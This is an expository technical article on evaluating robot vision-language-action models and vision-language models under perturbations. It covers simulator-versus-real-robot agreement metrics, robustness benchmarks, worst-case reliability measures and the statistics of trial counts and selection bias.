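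A vision-language-action (VLA) model's mistakes change its next camera images. If the gripper stops 2 cm short of a cup, the wrist camera shows the cup from an angle that may not occur in the training demonstrations, which makes another mistake more likely.

Much therefore depends on whether the model can recover. Suppose a robot that is on course goes off course with probability e at each step, and a robot that is off course gets back with probability r. In the long run,

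share of time on course = r / (r + e)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the share is 95%. Doubling e lowers it only to 91%. But if e stays at 0.01 and r falls to 0.02, because the model has never seen what the scene looks like after a mistake, the share drops to 67%. We can estimate e from recordings of successful demonstrations, but they contain little information about r because the robot rarely goes off course in them. This may be partly why *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a VLA's error in predicting recorded actions poorly predicted its performance on a real robot.

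### Training on the simulator before the test

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *vla-eval*, an audit with an open testing toolkit, that most vision-language-action models (VLAs) need fine-tuning for each benchmark, so many of their simulator scores are not zero-shot. For LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations of the same tasks they test it on. If an evaluator then moves the camera, the model is performing a task it was trained on from a new camera position.

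Jain and colleagues come closer to a zero-shot test. They fine-tune each model briefly on one set of simulated scenes and test it in others, with different objects and tasks, so the simulator's general look is familiar but the test scenes are new. In a fully zero-shot test, a model trained only on real robots runs in the simulator unchanged. A low score is then hard to interpret, because the cause may be either poor skill at the task or just the artificial images.

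### Seven changes to familiar tasks

In October 2025, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten public VLAs on LIBERO tasks and changed one thing at a time. On the unaltered tasks, the models succeeded in 76.5% to 97.6% of trials. Averaging the published drops over the ten models gives this table, in percentage points:

| What changes | Mean drop | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
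|---|---|---|---|
| Position and field of view of the outside camera | 62.1 | 19.1 | 90.9 |
| Starting pose of the robot arm | 60.1 | 44.9 | 87.6 |
| Noise and blur in the images | 39.8 | 9.7 | 70.3 |
| Layout (extra objects, or the target in another place) | 29.7 | 15.2 | 60.9 |
| Lighting | 29.6 | 6.0 | 72.1 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25.3 | 14.0 | 49.7 |
| Textures of table and background | 23.1 | 2.8 | 64.6 |

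The seven kinds of change aren't measured on a common scale of strength, so the table doesn't show that moving a camera is generally worse than changing the light. Differences between models under the same change are easier to interpret. UniVLA succeeded in 95.2% of unaltered trials and π0-FAST in 85.5%. When the outside camera was moved, UniVLA succeeded in 4.3% and π0-FAST in 66.4%. Anyone who chose UniVLA for its 10-point lead would therefore get a success rate 62 points lower than π0-FAST's if the camera were moved.

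A camera on the robot's wrist seems to help when the outside camera is moved. In that test, OpenVLA-OFT, which uses a wrist camera, succeeded in 59.7% of trials, while a version without one succeeded in 16.8%, although the two were within 2 points of each other on the unaltered tasks. The test favours models that use both cameras, because it leaves the wrist view as it was in training. Fei and colleagues also replaced the outside view with black frames in three models that have a wrist camera. These models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of trials, which helps to explain why changes in lighting did little harm to some models.

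To test whether the models recognise the objects they pick up, the researchers added extra objects to the table and, separately, moved the target object. The extra objects reduced the success rate only a little for five of the ten models. Moving the target reduced success much more. The models had apparently learned where the target usually stands, which is enough to succeed on the original benchmark.

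### Evidence that some models ignore the instruction

A drop of only 14 to 16 points when instructions are reworded could mean that a model can interpret many phrasings or that it makes little use of the words. Fei and colleagues tested this by giving OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction. Its success rate hardly changed on LIBERO's object tasks and fell significantly only on the long tasks, which have several stages. A model can succeed without an instruction if each training scene is paired with one goal, because it can then infer the goal from the image.

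They also changed the goal by asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the robot had learned to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and recordings show that the robot tended to carry out the original task. Its 97% score on LIBERO therefore does not show that it will fetch a different item when asked.

Fei and colleagues conclude that the models tend to ignore instructions completely. That conclusion is too strong for their own results, since OpenVLA, the older model on which OpenVLA-OFT is based, lost 49.7 points when only the instructions were reworded.

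### Faults in sensors, commands and motors

Noise and blur affect only what a robot sees. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, also disturb the readings of the robot's own joints, delay or drop commands on their way to the motors, and add misleading text to instructions. Their test applies 22 such faults at three strengths to 40 LIBERO tasks, with five random starting conditions per task. That makes 13,200 trials per model, plus 200 without any fault, or 93,800 for seven models:

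| Model | Success without faults | Mean success with faults |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.00 | 62.68 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.50 | 59.50 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.00 | 57.38 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.00 | 49.67 |
| CogACT | 94.00 | 58.33 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.50 | 48.64 |
| UniVLA | 79.00 | 39.68 |

The scores with and without faults have a rank correlation of 0.88, so the score without faults is a fair guide to how the models rank with them here. In the one clear reversal, AVA-VLA leads CogACT by 1 point without faults and trails it by almost 9 with them. But the 1-point lead is only two trials out of 200, which is too small to show that AVA-VLA is better without faults.

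One of the 22 faults, a distracting second request in the instruction, contributes about 3 of the 9 points in the new gap. Under this fault, AVA-VLA's success rate falls almost to zero, while CogACT's falls by less than half. The gap would be smaller for a robot that only receives one plain request at a time.

OpenVLA-OFT fails almost completely on the same fault, keeping only 0.4% of its normal success when the instruction contains a distraction. It keeps about 65% when the instruction is reworded, vague or misspelt. A model that ignored the words entirely would lose nothing in either case, so the words evidently affect what OpenVLA-OFT does, though the effect may depend more on the format of the text than on its meaning.

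Chen and colleagues make instructions vague by leaving out information but keep the original goal, so a robot that picks a different object consistent with the vague request still fails the trial. The flipped photographs in VLM-RobustBench had the same flaw.

Some faults, such as late or lost commands, have no counterpart in tests on still images. Delays hurt every model more than dropped commands did. On average, the models kept 48% of their normal success with delays and 70% with dropped commands. Delays probably do more harm because a late command responds to a scene that has since changed, whereas after a dropped command the model can observe the scene again and retry. Averages over fault strengths can also hide near-total failures. For example, π0.5 has the highest mean with faults, but it keeps only 0.5% of its normal success under strong motion blur.

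### How the test code changes the score

UniVLA succeeds in 95.2% of unaltered trials in LIBERO-Plus and 79.0% in LIBERO-MOR. Chen and colleagues stop every trial after 220 steps, which may explain part of the difference. The two teams may also have used different versions of the model or connected it to the simulator differently.

Choi and colleagues showed how much such connections matter by rerunning published tests of six VLAs and comparing intermediate values with those from the original code whenever a score came out wrong. Taking the robot's state from the wrong source lowered X-VLA's success rate on LIBERO from 97.8% to 42%. A different convention for rotation angles lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on the long tasks from 95% to 56%. On another simulator, SIMPLER, GR00T scored zero until they restored a gripper position reading that the official version doesn't supply. None of these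 settings was obvious from the published descriptions.

These losses, caused by setup errors, are much larger than the usual differences between published scores. Once the settings were right, all six models came within 2.1 points of their published LIBERO scores, but gaps of up to 8 points remained on SIMPLER. An engineer who tests a downloaded VLA should reproduce its published score before changing the camera or the lighting, because otherwise a setup error can look like poor robustness.

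The audit also collected 657 published results on 17 benchmarks. Of more than 509 models, 81% had a score on only one benchmark, and 6% had scores on three or more. Most VLAs therefore have no average over benchmarks to examine. For these models, an engineer also cannot use the method Ok and colleagues applied to generative VLMs, which leaves out one benchmark and predicts it from the others.

### Measuring agreement between simulator and robot

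To find out whether a simulator's scores mean anything for a real robot, researchers run the same models on matching tasks in both. They then usually report two numbers. Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If R(i) is model i's real score and S(i) its simulated score, then

r = sum of (R(i) − mean R)(S(i) − mean S) / √[sum of (R(i) − mean R)² × sum of (S(i) − mean S)²]

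Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are. For each model, the evaluator looks for other models that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real difference in score among them, or zero if there are none. MMRV is the mean of these values over all N models:

MMRV = (1/N) × sum over i of the largest |R(i) − R(j)| among models j that the simulator puts in the wrong order with i

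An invented example with three models shows how the two can disagree:

| | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 60 | 65 |
| Model C | 20 | 10 |

Here r is 0.96, even though the simulator ranks B above A and someone who chooses B on that basis loses 10 points on the real robot. The correlation is high almost entirely because of C, without which r would be −1. A and B each have a largest violation of 10 points and C has none, so MMRV is 20/3, or 6.7 points.

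Neither r nor MMRV measures whether simulated success rates match real ones. If a simulator reported exactly half of every real success rate, r would be 1 and MMRV would be 0. A team that requires 90% success has to compare the simulated and real rates directly.

### Scenes rebuilt from video

PolaRiS is a system that copies real scenes into a simulator. The user films a scene for two to five minutes, software reconstructs its shape and appearance, and a physics engine calculates how objects move. Jain and colleagues copied six real scenes, each with one task, such as putting food in a bowl or stacking blocks. They tested VLAs from four families, running each model 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its simulated copy, and scored partial progress as well as success.

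Before the test, the researchers fine-tuned every model on a mixture of real data and about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. Real and simulated scores then correlated at 0.9 on average, and at 0.81 in the worst of the six scenes. Without the fine-tuning, the agreement was too weak to rank the models, seemingly because of how the simulated images looked. One model's performance fell by about 25% when the researchers gave it simulated images with real movement, but did not fall when they gave it real images with simulated movement.

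LIBERO was a much worse predictor of real-robot performance for the same models. Jain and colleagues ran 4,500 LIBERO trials per model, 15 times as many as in PolaRiS. Nearly all the models scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good. More trials could not have fixed this, because the LIBERO tasks were too easy after fine-tuning to tell the models apart.

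The small number of models limits what one can conclude from an r of 0.9. Even with five models drawn at random, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.1 to 0.99. Similar results in all six scenes add some support, but they come from the same few models. PolaRiS scores also correlated at 0.98 with RoboArena, a public ranking based on real trials in many places. Jain and colleagues still advise against replacing real tests with simulation, since their six tasks involve only rigid objects and leave out cloth, soft materials and complicated contact.

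### Agreement for each kind of change

A simulator can rank models well after one kind of change and badly after another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a study from June, checked this for five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks. It compares three simulators with a real robot, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. Each cell below gives the rank correlation with the real robot, followed by MMRV in percentage points:

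| What changes | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality and lighting | 0.00; 18.8 | 0.70; 10.2 | 0.60; 4.6 |
| Layout | 0.80; 1.6 | 0.30; 5.6 | 0.90; 0.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 1.00; 0.0 | 0.20; 22.6 | 0.60; 4.2 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.50; 3.5 | not tested | 0.70; 2.3 |

VLA-Arena reproduced the models' real-robot order perfectly after changes of wording but not at all after changes to the image, so its average rank correlation of 0.58 describes neither case. The row for image changes also shows why MMRV is worth reporting. SIMPLER has a slightly higher rank correlation than REALM there, but its MMRV is more than twice as large because it misorders models that are further apart on the real robot.

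The differences between simulators may matter less to someone who only needs to pick the best model. On the real robot, π0.5 came first under three of the four kinds of change. It came first under all four in both REALM and VLA-Arena, so either would have led to the same choice.

These correlations are rough because, with only five models, a random order reaches 0.6 or more about one time in six. The real scores are also uncertain. The researchers ran five real trials per task for each model and kind of change, or 45 trials over nine tasks, which gives a standard error of up to 7.5 points. Repeating the experiment could therefore change the models' ranking on the real robot.

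The simulators also differ in which changes lower success most. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects had the largest effect, followed by a changed layout. REALM showed the same order. In VLA-Arena, a changed layout had the largest effect and unfamiliar objects had a far smaller one, so a developer who relied on it might prioritize the problem that matters less on the real robot. The study concludes that simulators with more realistic failures also rank models more accurately, but three simulators are too few to establish this.

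Fine-tuning on a little simulated data improved REALM's average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the pattern of failures became less realistic than with none, probably because the models had begun to memorise the tasks and reacted less to changes such as a new instruction. Jain and colleagues likewise found that too much fine-tuning weakened the agreement between simulated and real results. Ten was judged best for these five models using the same real results that the simulation was supposed to predict, so it needs to be tested on other models.

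### Simulators learned from video

A video model can replace the physics engine. In *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the VLA receives an image and chooses a movement, and a video model trained on recordings of real robots generates the next image, which goes back to the VLA. This cycle continues for 30 seconds. No one has to build the scene, since one starting image from each camera is enough.

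The video model's errors accumulate along with the VLA's. For example, a cup may disappear from the gripper and then be missing from every later picture. Jain and colleagues tried an earlier video model, Ctrl-World, and found that such errors led to an MMRV of 22 points. Jeon and colleagues reduce the problem by training their model partly on its own imperfect pictures, so that it learns to continue from them, and partly on real ones, so that it still follows the robot's movements.

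GPT-4o then grades each video from 0 to 5 for progress and is instructed to give credit for whatever the robot achieved before the video went wrong. Across eight VLAs and 4,186 generated trials that started from real RoboArena scenes, the scores correlated with the RoboArena ranking at r = 0.989, with a rank correlation of 0.970. Scoring each video only as success or failure lowered the rank correlation to 0.922. The whole test took about 100 hours on one H100 GPU and required no fine-tuning of the VLAs.

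Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel, a spacecraft and an operating room. The scores still correlated at 0.970 with RoboArena, and the researchers suggest that the method could assess robots before deployment in such places. But the RoboArena trials took place in ordinary surroundings, so the result shows only that the edited scenery hardly changed how the robot models ranked in the video model. Dust, darkness or uneven ground in a real mine could change the ranking, and the video model may not reproduce their effects. Validating the simulator for that use would require trials in a mine or somewhere very similar.

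### Why very unequal models make a simulator look good

Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, compared six VLAs on seven tasks, with 20 real and 200 simulated trials per model and task:

| Model | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 65.7 | 64.9 |
| π0.5 | 63.6 | 64.5 |
| π0 | 53.6 | 58.1 |
| OpenVLA | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| NORA-Long | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| SmolVLA | 2.1 | 1.6 |

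The levels agree closely, with a correlation of r = 0.998 calculated from this table. But three models are strong and three barely work, so almost any simulator that separated these groups would get a high correlation. If it gave all the strong models one score and all the weak models another, r would be 0.99. Even if it swapped the scores of X-VLA and π0, reversing the order of the three strong models, r would still be 0.98.

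Wang and colleagues trained one copy of each model on real demonstrations and a separate copy on simulated ones. The agreement between the real and simulated results therefore shows that the same kinds of model do well in both settings, but not that the simulator could test a finished model taken from a real robot.

A better test of the simulator for close comparisons would use models about as similar as the candidates, such as several versions of one VLA saved during training. It would run them under each change that matters, because agreement on unaltered tasks is weak evidence that the simulator reproduces failures after a moved camera or a new instruction. For X-VLA and π0.5, even the real trials don't establish which model is better. Their difference of 2.1 points is three successes out of 140, and confirming a difference that small would take roughly 4,000 real trials per model. An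 engineer should instead treat the two as tied and compare their performance under the faults most likely to occur on site.

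## Measuring worst-case and per-condition reliability

An engineer who tests two robot models under every fault likely to occur on site gets a table of success rates, with a row for each fault and a column for each model. Testing VLMs in fog, rain and darkness produces the same kind of table. Jain and colleagues point out that people who deploy robot models often need to know how a model performs in a particular environment as well as on average. When there are many conditions, the engineer also has to summarise each model's results, and the right summary depends on what people can do when the model fails.

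### Summaries of the bad conditions

Suppose a company's outdoor cameras meet five conditions (all figures are invented):

| Condition | Share of use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 50% | 92 |
| Rain | 25% | 88 |
| Dusk | 15% | 80 |
| Fog | 6% | 65 |
| Snow at night | 4% | 40 |

The average weighted by use is 85.5%. To describe the low end, sort the K conditions so that a(1) is the lowest accuracy, a(2) the next lowest, and so on. Two simple measures are

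minimum accuracy = a(1)

mean of the worst k = [a(1) + a(2) + ... + a(k)] / k

The minimum here is 40%. It suits a system that must work in every listed condition because nobody can switch it off, such as a camera that guards a railway crossing. But it depends on a single score, which may be inaccurate. The mean of the two lowest scores is 52.5%. This kind of measure, which Shao and colleagues applied to classes, is steadier and suits comparing models when nobody knows how often each condition occurs.

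If the company does know the frequencies, it can use conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages over the worst fraction α of cases:

conditional value at risk(α) = (1/α) × sum over conditions c of u(c) × a(c)

Here u(c) is the part of condition c's share that falls within the worst α of use. The worst 10% consists of snow at night (4% of use, 40% accuracy) and fog (6% of use, 65% accuracy), so the value is (4 × 40 + 6 × 65)/10 = 55%. The worst 20% also includes some of the dusk images, which raises the value to 67.5%. At α = 100%, the measure equals the ordinary average. It suits a company that can tolerate a bad hour but has to plan for the worst tenth of the year.

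A company whose staff can take over in bad conditions needs to know how often they would have to:

share below the required level L = (number of conditions with a(c) < L) / K

If the required accuracy is 75%, two of the five conditions fail. Those two make up only 10% of use, and that share is the figure to use for planning staff hours. Neither the number of failing conditions nor their share of use measures how far accuracy falls below 75%, so a condition at 74% counts the same as one at 0%.

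### How the measure changes the choice of model

The choice of measure decides which Qwen3-VL model ranks first on MMBench in VLM-RobustBench, the test of 133 image conditions. These values follow from the clean accuracies and accuracy drops that Saxena and colleagues published:

| Measure | 4B model | 8B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.4 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| Mean over the 133 conditions | 86.5 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
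| Minimum over the 133 conditions | 62.1 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| Mean of the worst two | 62.4 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
| Minimum without upsampling | 62.6 | 63.2 | 67.5 |

The 30B model is the most accurate on clean images and on average, but the smallest model has the highest minimum accuracy. Its minimum is 0.8 points higher than the 30B model's, a difference of about seven questions. Assuming the two models disagree on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of that difference is about 1.5 points, so the data do not show which model has the higher minimum.

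All three minimums come from strong upsampling, which may have cropped the images as well as enlarging them. Without upsampling, the worst condition is strong elastic warping, and the 30B model leads the 4B model by 4.9 points. A company whose software never enlarges images sixfold should leave upsampling out of the comparison and choose the 30B model.

Saxena and colleagues also report the share of conditions in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. This share is 3.8% for the 4B and 30B models and 5.3% for the 8B model. The measure allows lower accuracy from models with lower clean accuracy, so the 4B model passes a condition at 79.6%, while the 30B model needs 81.6%. When an application requires a fixed level of accuracy, it is better to compare all models against that level.

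### The worst subgroup of a given size

Real images differ in many ways at once, so a list of conditions may miss the bad combinations. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the attributes recorded with each image, such as place, year and cloud cover. They then look for the worst result over any subgroup that makes up at least a share α of the data. In terms of accuracy, the measure is

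worst-subgroup accuracy(α) = lowest mean of p(Z) over all subgroups with a share of at least α

The expected accuracy on images with attributes Z is p(Z). The worst subgroup consists of the images with the lowest p(Z), so its average accuracy equals the conditional value at risk of p(Z).

Defining subgroups by attributes keeps the measure from becoming trivial. If an evaluator could pick individual images after seeing the answers, the worst fifth for any model with 90% accuracy would contain all of the model's mistakes and have an accuracy of 50%.

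Most combinations of attributes occur too rarely to measure p(Z) directly. The researchers therefore train a predictor on half of the images to estimate the model's loss from the attributes. They apply it to the other half and select the share α with the highest predicted loss. They then correct for the predictor's errors, in the simplest case by reporting the actual average loss on the selected images. A poor predictor will miss some of the hard images and make the model look better than it is.

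Li and colleagues advise choosing α from the size of the smallest group that needs protection. In their blood thinner dosing data, the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over made up 5%, so they set α to 5%. If no size is easy to justify, the evaluator can instead set the required performance and report the smallest α at which the worst subgroup still meets it. A result of 8% means that every subgroup with at least 8% of the data performs acceptably.

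They tested whether the measure helps to choose among four models that classify land use in satellite images. One is a CLIP model whose weights are a mixture of zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, and the others are fine-tuned networks that started from ImageNet training. The loss in the table penalises confident mistakes heavily, and lower is better:

| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Average loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
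|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP mixture | 61 | 2.78 | 56 | 38 |
| DenseNet, ordinary training | 61 | 2.78 | 53 | 33 |
| DenseNet, trained for stability across domains | 59 | 2.44 | 51 | 31 |
| DPN-68 | 61 | 2.75 | 53 | 31 |

On the older images, the second DenseNet had the lowest average loss, while the CLIP mixture had the lowest worst-subgroup loss. The CLIP mixture was also the most accurate on the newer images, both overall and in Africa. This is encouraging, but the test essentially compares one CLIP model with three related models. The CLIP mixture's lower worst-subgroup loss may also come partly from making mistakes with less confidence rather than making fewer.

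### Why the largest observed drop is too large

The lowest score among many conditions, such as clusters of images, is partly due to chance, so on average it is below the true minimum. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies the opposite bias in A/B tests, where the winning version's measured result overstates what it will achieve.

The bias grows with the number of conditions. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every condition, and the evaluator tests each condition on 100 different images. The lowest measured score averages about 75% with five conditions, 71% with 42 and 69% with 133. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) shows that when all conditions are equally hard, the bias grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number, so a few conditions are enough to cause most of it.

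VLM-RobustBench's 42 weak alterations show how much this matters in practice. If an alteration has no true effect but changes some answers from right to wrong and equally many from wrong to right, then

standard error of the drop = √(share of answers that change / number of questions)

The largest drop that Saxena and colleagues report for Qwen3-VL-4B under weak alterations on MMMU-Pro is 2.8 points, and chance alone could produce a drop nearly that large. If 8% of the answers change across the stated 532 questions, the standard error of each drop is 1.2 points, and the largest of 42 independent drops would average about 2.7 points by chance.

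The 8% is an assumption, and probably too high. Counts averaged over the models imply that weak alterations changed about 4% of the MMMU-Pro answers, which lowers the expected maximum to 1.9 points. That figure assumes a test of 532 questions, but several of the published MMMU-Pro accuracies are impossible with 532, and all of them fit 324. With 4% of 324 questions, the expected maximum is 2.4 points. The 42 drops also come from the same questions, so they are not independent, which usually makes the expected maximum smaller.

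Part of the 2.8-point drop is probably real, because weak glass blur is the worst weak alteration, or tied for worst, for all nine models that answer directly. This would rarely happen by chance with 42 alterations, although the evidence is weaker because all the models saw the same altered images. On MMBench, chance explains much less of the drop. Qwen3-VL-4B's largest drop under weak alterations is 7.0 points, while the largest drop expected by chance alone is only about 1.2.

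Saxena and colleagues fixed the random seeds of their alterations, which makes the result repeatable, but a different set of questions would still have produced different drops in accuracy.

### Allowing for the search

The cheapest improvement is to compare each question with its own altered copy. If b is the share of questions that change from right to wrong, h the share that change from wrong to right, and n the number of questions, then

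standard error of the drop = √[(b + h − (b − h)²) / n]

On MMBench, weak alterations had average shares of 1.8% and 1.05%, so the paired standard error is about 0.6 points. Treating the clean and altered results as separate samples would raise it to about 1.6 points, and reaching the same precision would then take seven times as many questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the same question-by-question comparison for two models. Their separate confidence intervals can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly nonzero.

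Pairing reduces the noise but does not correct for having searched 42 conditions. Suppose that under one alteration 30 answers change from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. If the alteration had no effect, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.04, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. Holm's method compares the smallest of m such probabilities with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one is too large. With 42 conditions the first threshold is 0.0012, so this result doesn't pass. Basavaraj and Chandel used Holm's method to compare four VLMs under stress. All the differences passed, but the comparison used 2,000 questions, and the smallest difference was about 5 points.

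Confidence intervals can also account for the search for the worst condition. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. For 42 conditions, extending each interval 3.24 standard errors gives at least a 95% chance that all 42 contain the true values, so the interval for the worst condition is valid however the evaluator chose that condition. But the interval is 65% wider and still centred on an estimate that is too extreme. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* examines this disadvantage.

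As with failing clusters of images, the evaluator can find the worst condition on half of the questions and measure it on the other half, which removes the selection bias for that condition. According to the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), an ordinary confidence interval on the second half is valid even if the evaluator searched the first half without a fixed rule. The second half has to contain data from every condition, since otherwise it may have none for the selected condition. All copies of a photograph should go into the same half so that chance results on that photograph don't affect both the selection and the measurement.

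The condition picked on the first half of the data may not be the true worst one. Berman and colleagues distinguish the true value of the selected option from the true value of the best option. For a worst case, the lowest score on all the data is on average below the true minimum, while the split-half estimate is on average at or above it. Reporting both gives a rough range for the true minimum.

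Halving the data also makes it harder to find the worst condition. The evaluator can swap the halves, repeat the procedure and average the two results, a method called cross-fitting. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were similar, while the uncorrected estimate did best when they differed widely. Strong upsampling on MMBench stands out so clearly that its estimate hardly needs correcting, but the estimates for the weak alterations on MMMU-Pro do need it. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) proposes a method based on randomisation that picked the best options more reliably than halving and gave intervals of similar or shorter length.

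### Partial pooling

Separate estimates for small groups tend to exaggerate the differences between them, as *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026) notes about health data. Partial pooling moves each estimate towards the mean of all the conditions, and moves the noisy ones furthest:

pooled estimate = mean + [τ² / (τ² + s²)] × (measured accuracy − mean)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies across conditions, and s is the standard error of the measured accuracy in a given condition. Suppose the mean is 80%, τ is 5 points, and the model scores 62% in fog. With 50 fog images, s is 6.9 points and the pooled estimate is 74%, but with 500 images the estimate falls to 65%.

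Pooling can make worst-case estimates dangerously optimistic. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) explains that pooled intervals may contain the true value 95% of the time on average over the groups but much less often for a group far from the mean. If accuracy in fog really is exceptionally low, pooling hides this by pulling its estimate toward the mean. A partial remedy is to allow for the possibility that a group does not resemble the others, so that its estimate moves less. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) applies this to a clinical trial with ten subtypes of disease.

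The result also depends on whether the evaluator pools over alterations or over models. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell 2.8 points under weak glass blur but did not fall under most other weak alterations, so pooling over alterations would shrink the estimated drop. Pooling over models would enlarge it, because glass blur lowered the nine models' accuracy by 5.5 points on average. Pooling over models is easier to defend here, since glass blur has a consistent effect across them.

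### How many trials each condition needs

Robot tests have far fewer trials per condition, so the uncertainty is much larger. For k successes in n trials, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95%. A robot that succeeds in 18 of 20 trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. With ten trials, as *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists for its robot experiments, nine successes are compatible with 60% to 98%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, also runs ten trials per task, and advises at least 100 for any claim about a single task.

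A perfect record leaves room for failures too. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

upper bound on the failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a robot completes 60 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 5%. To have 95% confidence that this bound holds in ten conditions at once, the robot would need about 104 trials without a failure in each condition.

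*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, estimates that comparing two models in one condition takes about 356 trials per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. Repeating the comparison in seven conditions would take nearly 2,500 trials per model. Few teams can run that many on a real robot, so most may do better to test two or three important conditions thoroughly.

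These numbers assume independent trials. The survey warns that robot trials may share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. If trials come in sessions of m, and results within a session correlate at ρ, then

effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Sixty trials run in six sessions of ten, with a within-session correlation of ρ = 0.2, give about as much information as 21 independent trials. If none of the sixty failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 13%, instead of the 5% that sixty independent trials would give. Spreading the trials over more days and setups takes longer but makes each trial more informative.

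### When the same input gets different answers

Many generative VLMs generate text partly at random, so one model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. The toolkit paper *evalci* (2026) notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Average accuracy doesn't measure how consistent a model is. Suppose two models both average 80%, but model A always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and always fails on the rest, while model B has an 80% chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. If nobody checks the answers and a task requires five correct answers in a row to the same question, A is the better choice because it succeeds on 80% of the questions and B on 33% (0.8⁵). If a person can check five attempts and keep a correct one, B is better because it succeeds on almost 100% of the questions,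 while A still succeeds on 80%.

To estimate the chance of r correct answers in a row, an evaluator can run each question R times, count its correct answers s, and average this fraction over the questions:

[s(s − 1) ... (s − r + 1)] / [R(R − 1) ... (R − r + 1)]

Raising each question's measured success rate to the power r would give too high an estimate on average, because rates that are too high by chance raise the estimate more than rates that are too low by chance reduce it.

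*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the randomness in a model's answers from the randomness in which questions the test contains. Repeated runs reduce only the randomness in the answers. With 400 questions and one run, A and B both have a standard error of 2 points. With ten runs, B's falls to 0.6, while A's stays at 2 because A gives the same answers every time. Counting the ten runs as 4,000 independent questions would make A's standard error three times too small. An evaluator should average each question's runs first and then calculate the standard error over the 400 averages.

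The order of averaging also matters for worst cases. If a model scores 60% in fog and 80% at night in one run, and 80% and 60% in the next, the lowest score in each run is 60%, but each condition averages 70% across the runs. The average of the minimums shows how low accuracy falls in a typical run's worst condition, while the minimum of the averages is the better guide to which condition is hardest.

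An evaluator can measure this noise by running the same model twice on the same clean images. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a comparison and also sets, before the test, the largest difference that would count as negligible. A company could decide in advance that a drop of up to 2 points is acceptable, and call a condition harmless only if the whole interval for the drop lies below 2. Without that rule, the company could mistake a small test's failure to detect a drop for evidence that the condition is harmless.

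### Whether the worst case is arbitrary

Adding a test condition can lower a model's worst-case score but never raise it. A critic could lower the score by simulating fog so thick that the image is blank, while a vendor could avoid a low score by leaving fog out of the test. One may therefore object that a worst-case score depends more on the tester's choice of conditions than on the model.

An average over conditions has the same weakness, since adding easy conditions raises it. A better approach is to choose the conditions before testing any model. The camera company could include every condition that occurs in at least 1% of its operating hours, at a severity exceeded in only 5% of the hours when that condition occurs. Past weather records and images determine how common and how severe each condition is, so neither the critic nor the vendor can adjust these figures to suit a result.

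A harsh new condition also has a limited effect on measures that take frequency into account. Adding a condition with a share w of use lowers the conditional value at risk by at most 100w/α points. For the worst 10% of use (α = 0.1), a condition that occurs 0.1% of the time can lower it by at most 1 point, even if the model fails completely there, whereas the minimum across conditions could fall to zero.

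A frequency threshold also creates a loophole, because a tester can exclude a condition by splitting it into smaller ones. Fog makes up 6% of the company's use, but if a tester splits it by hour of the day, each piece may fall below 1% and be left out. The plan therefore also has to define the boundaries between conditions. The worst-subgroup measure is less vulnerable to this problem because it can recombine small pieces into a subgroup large enough to be included.

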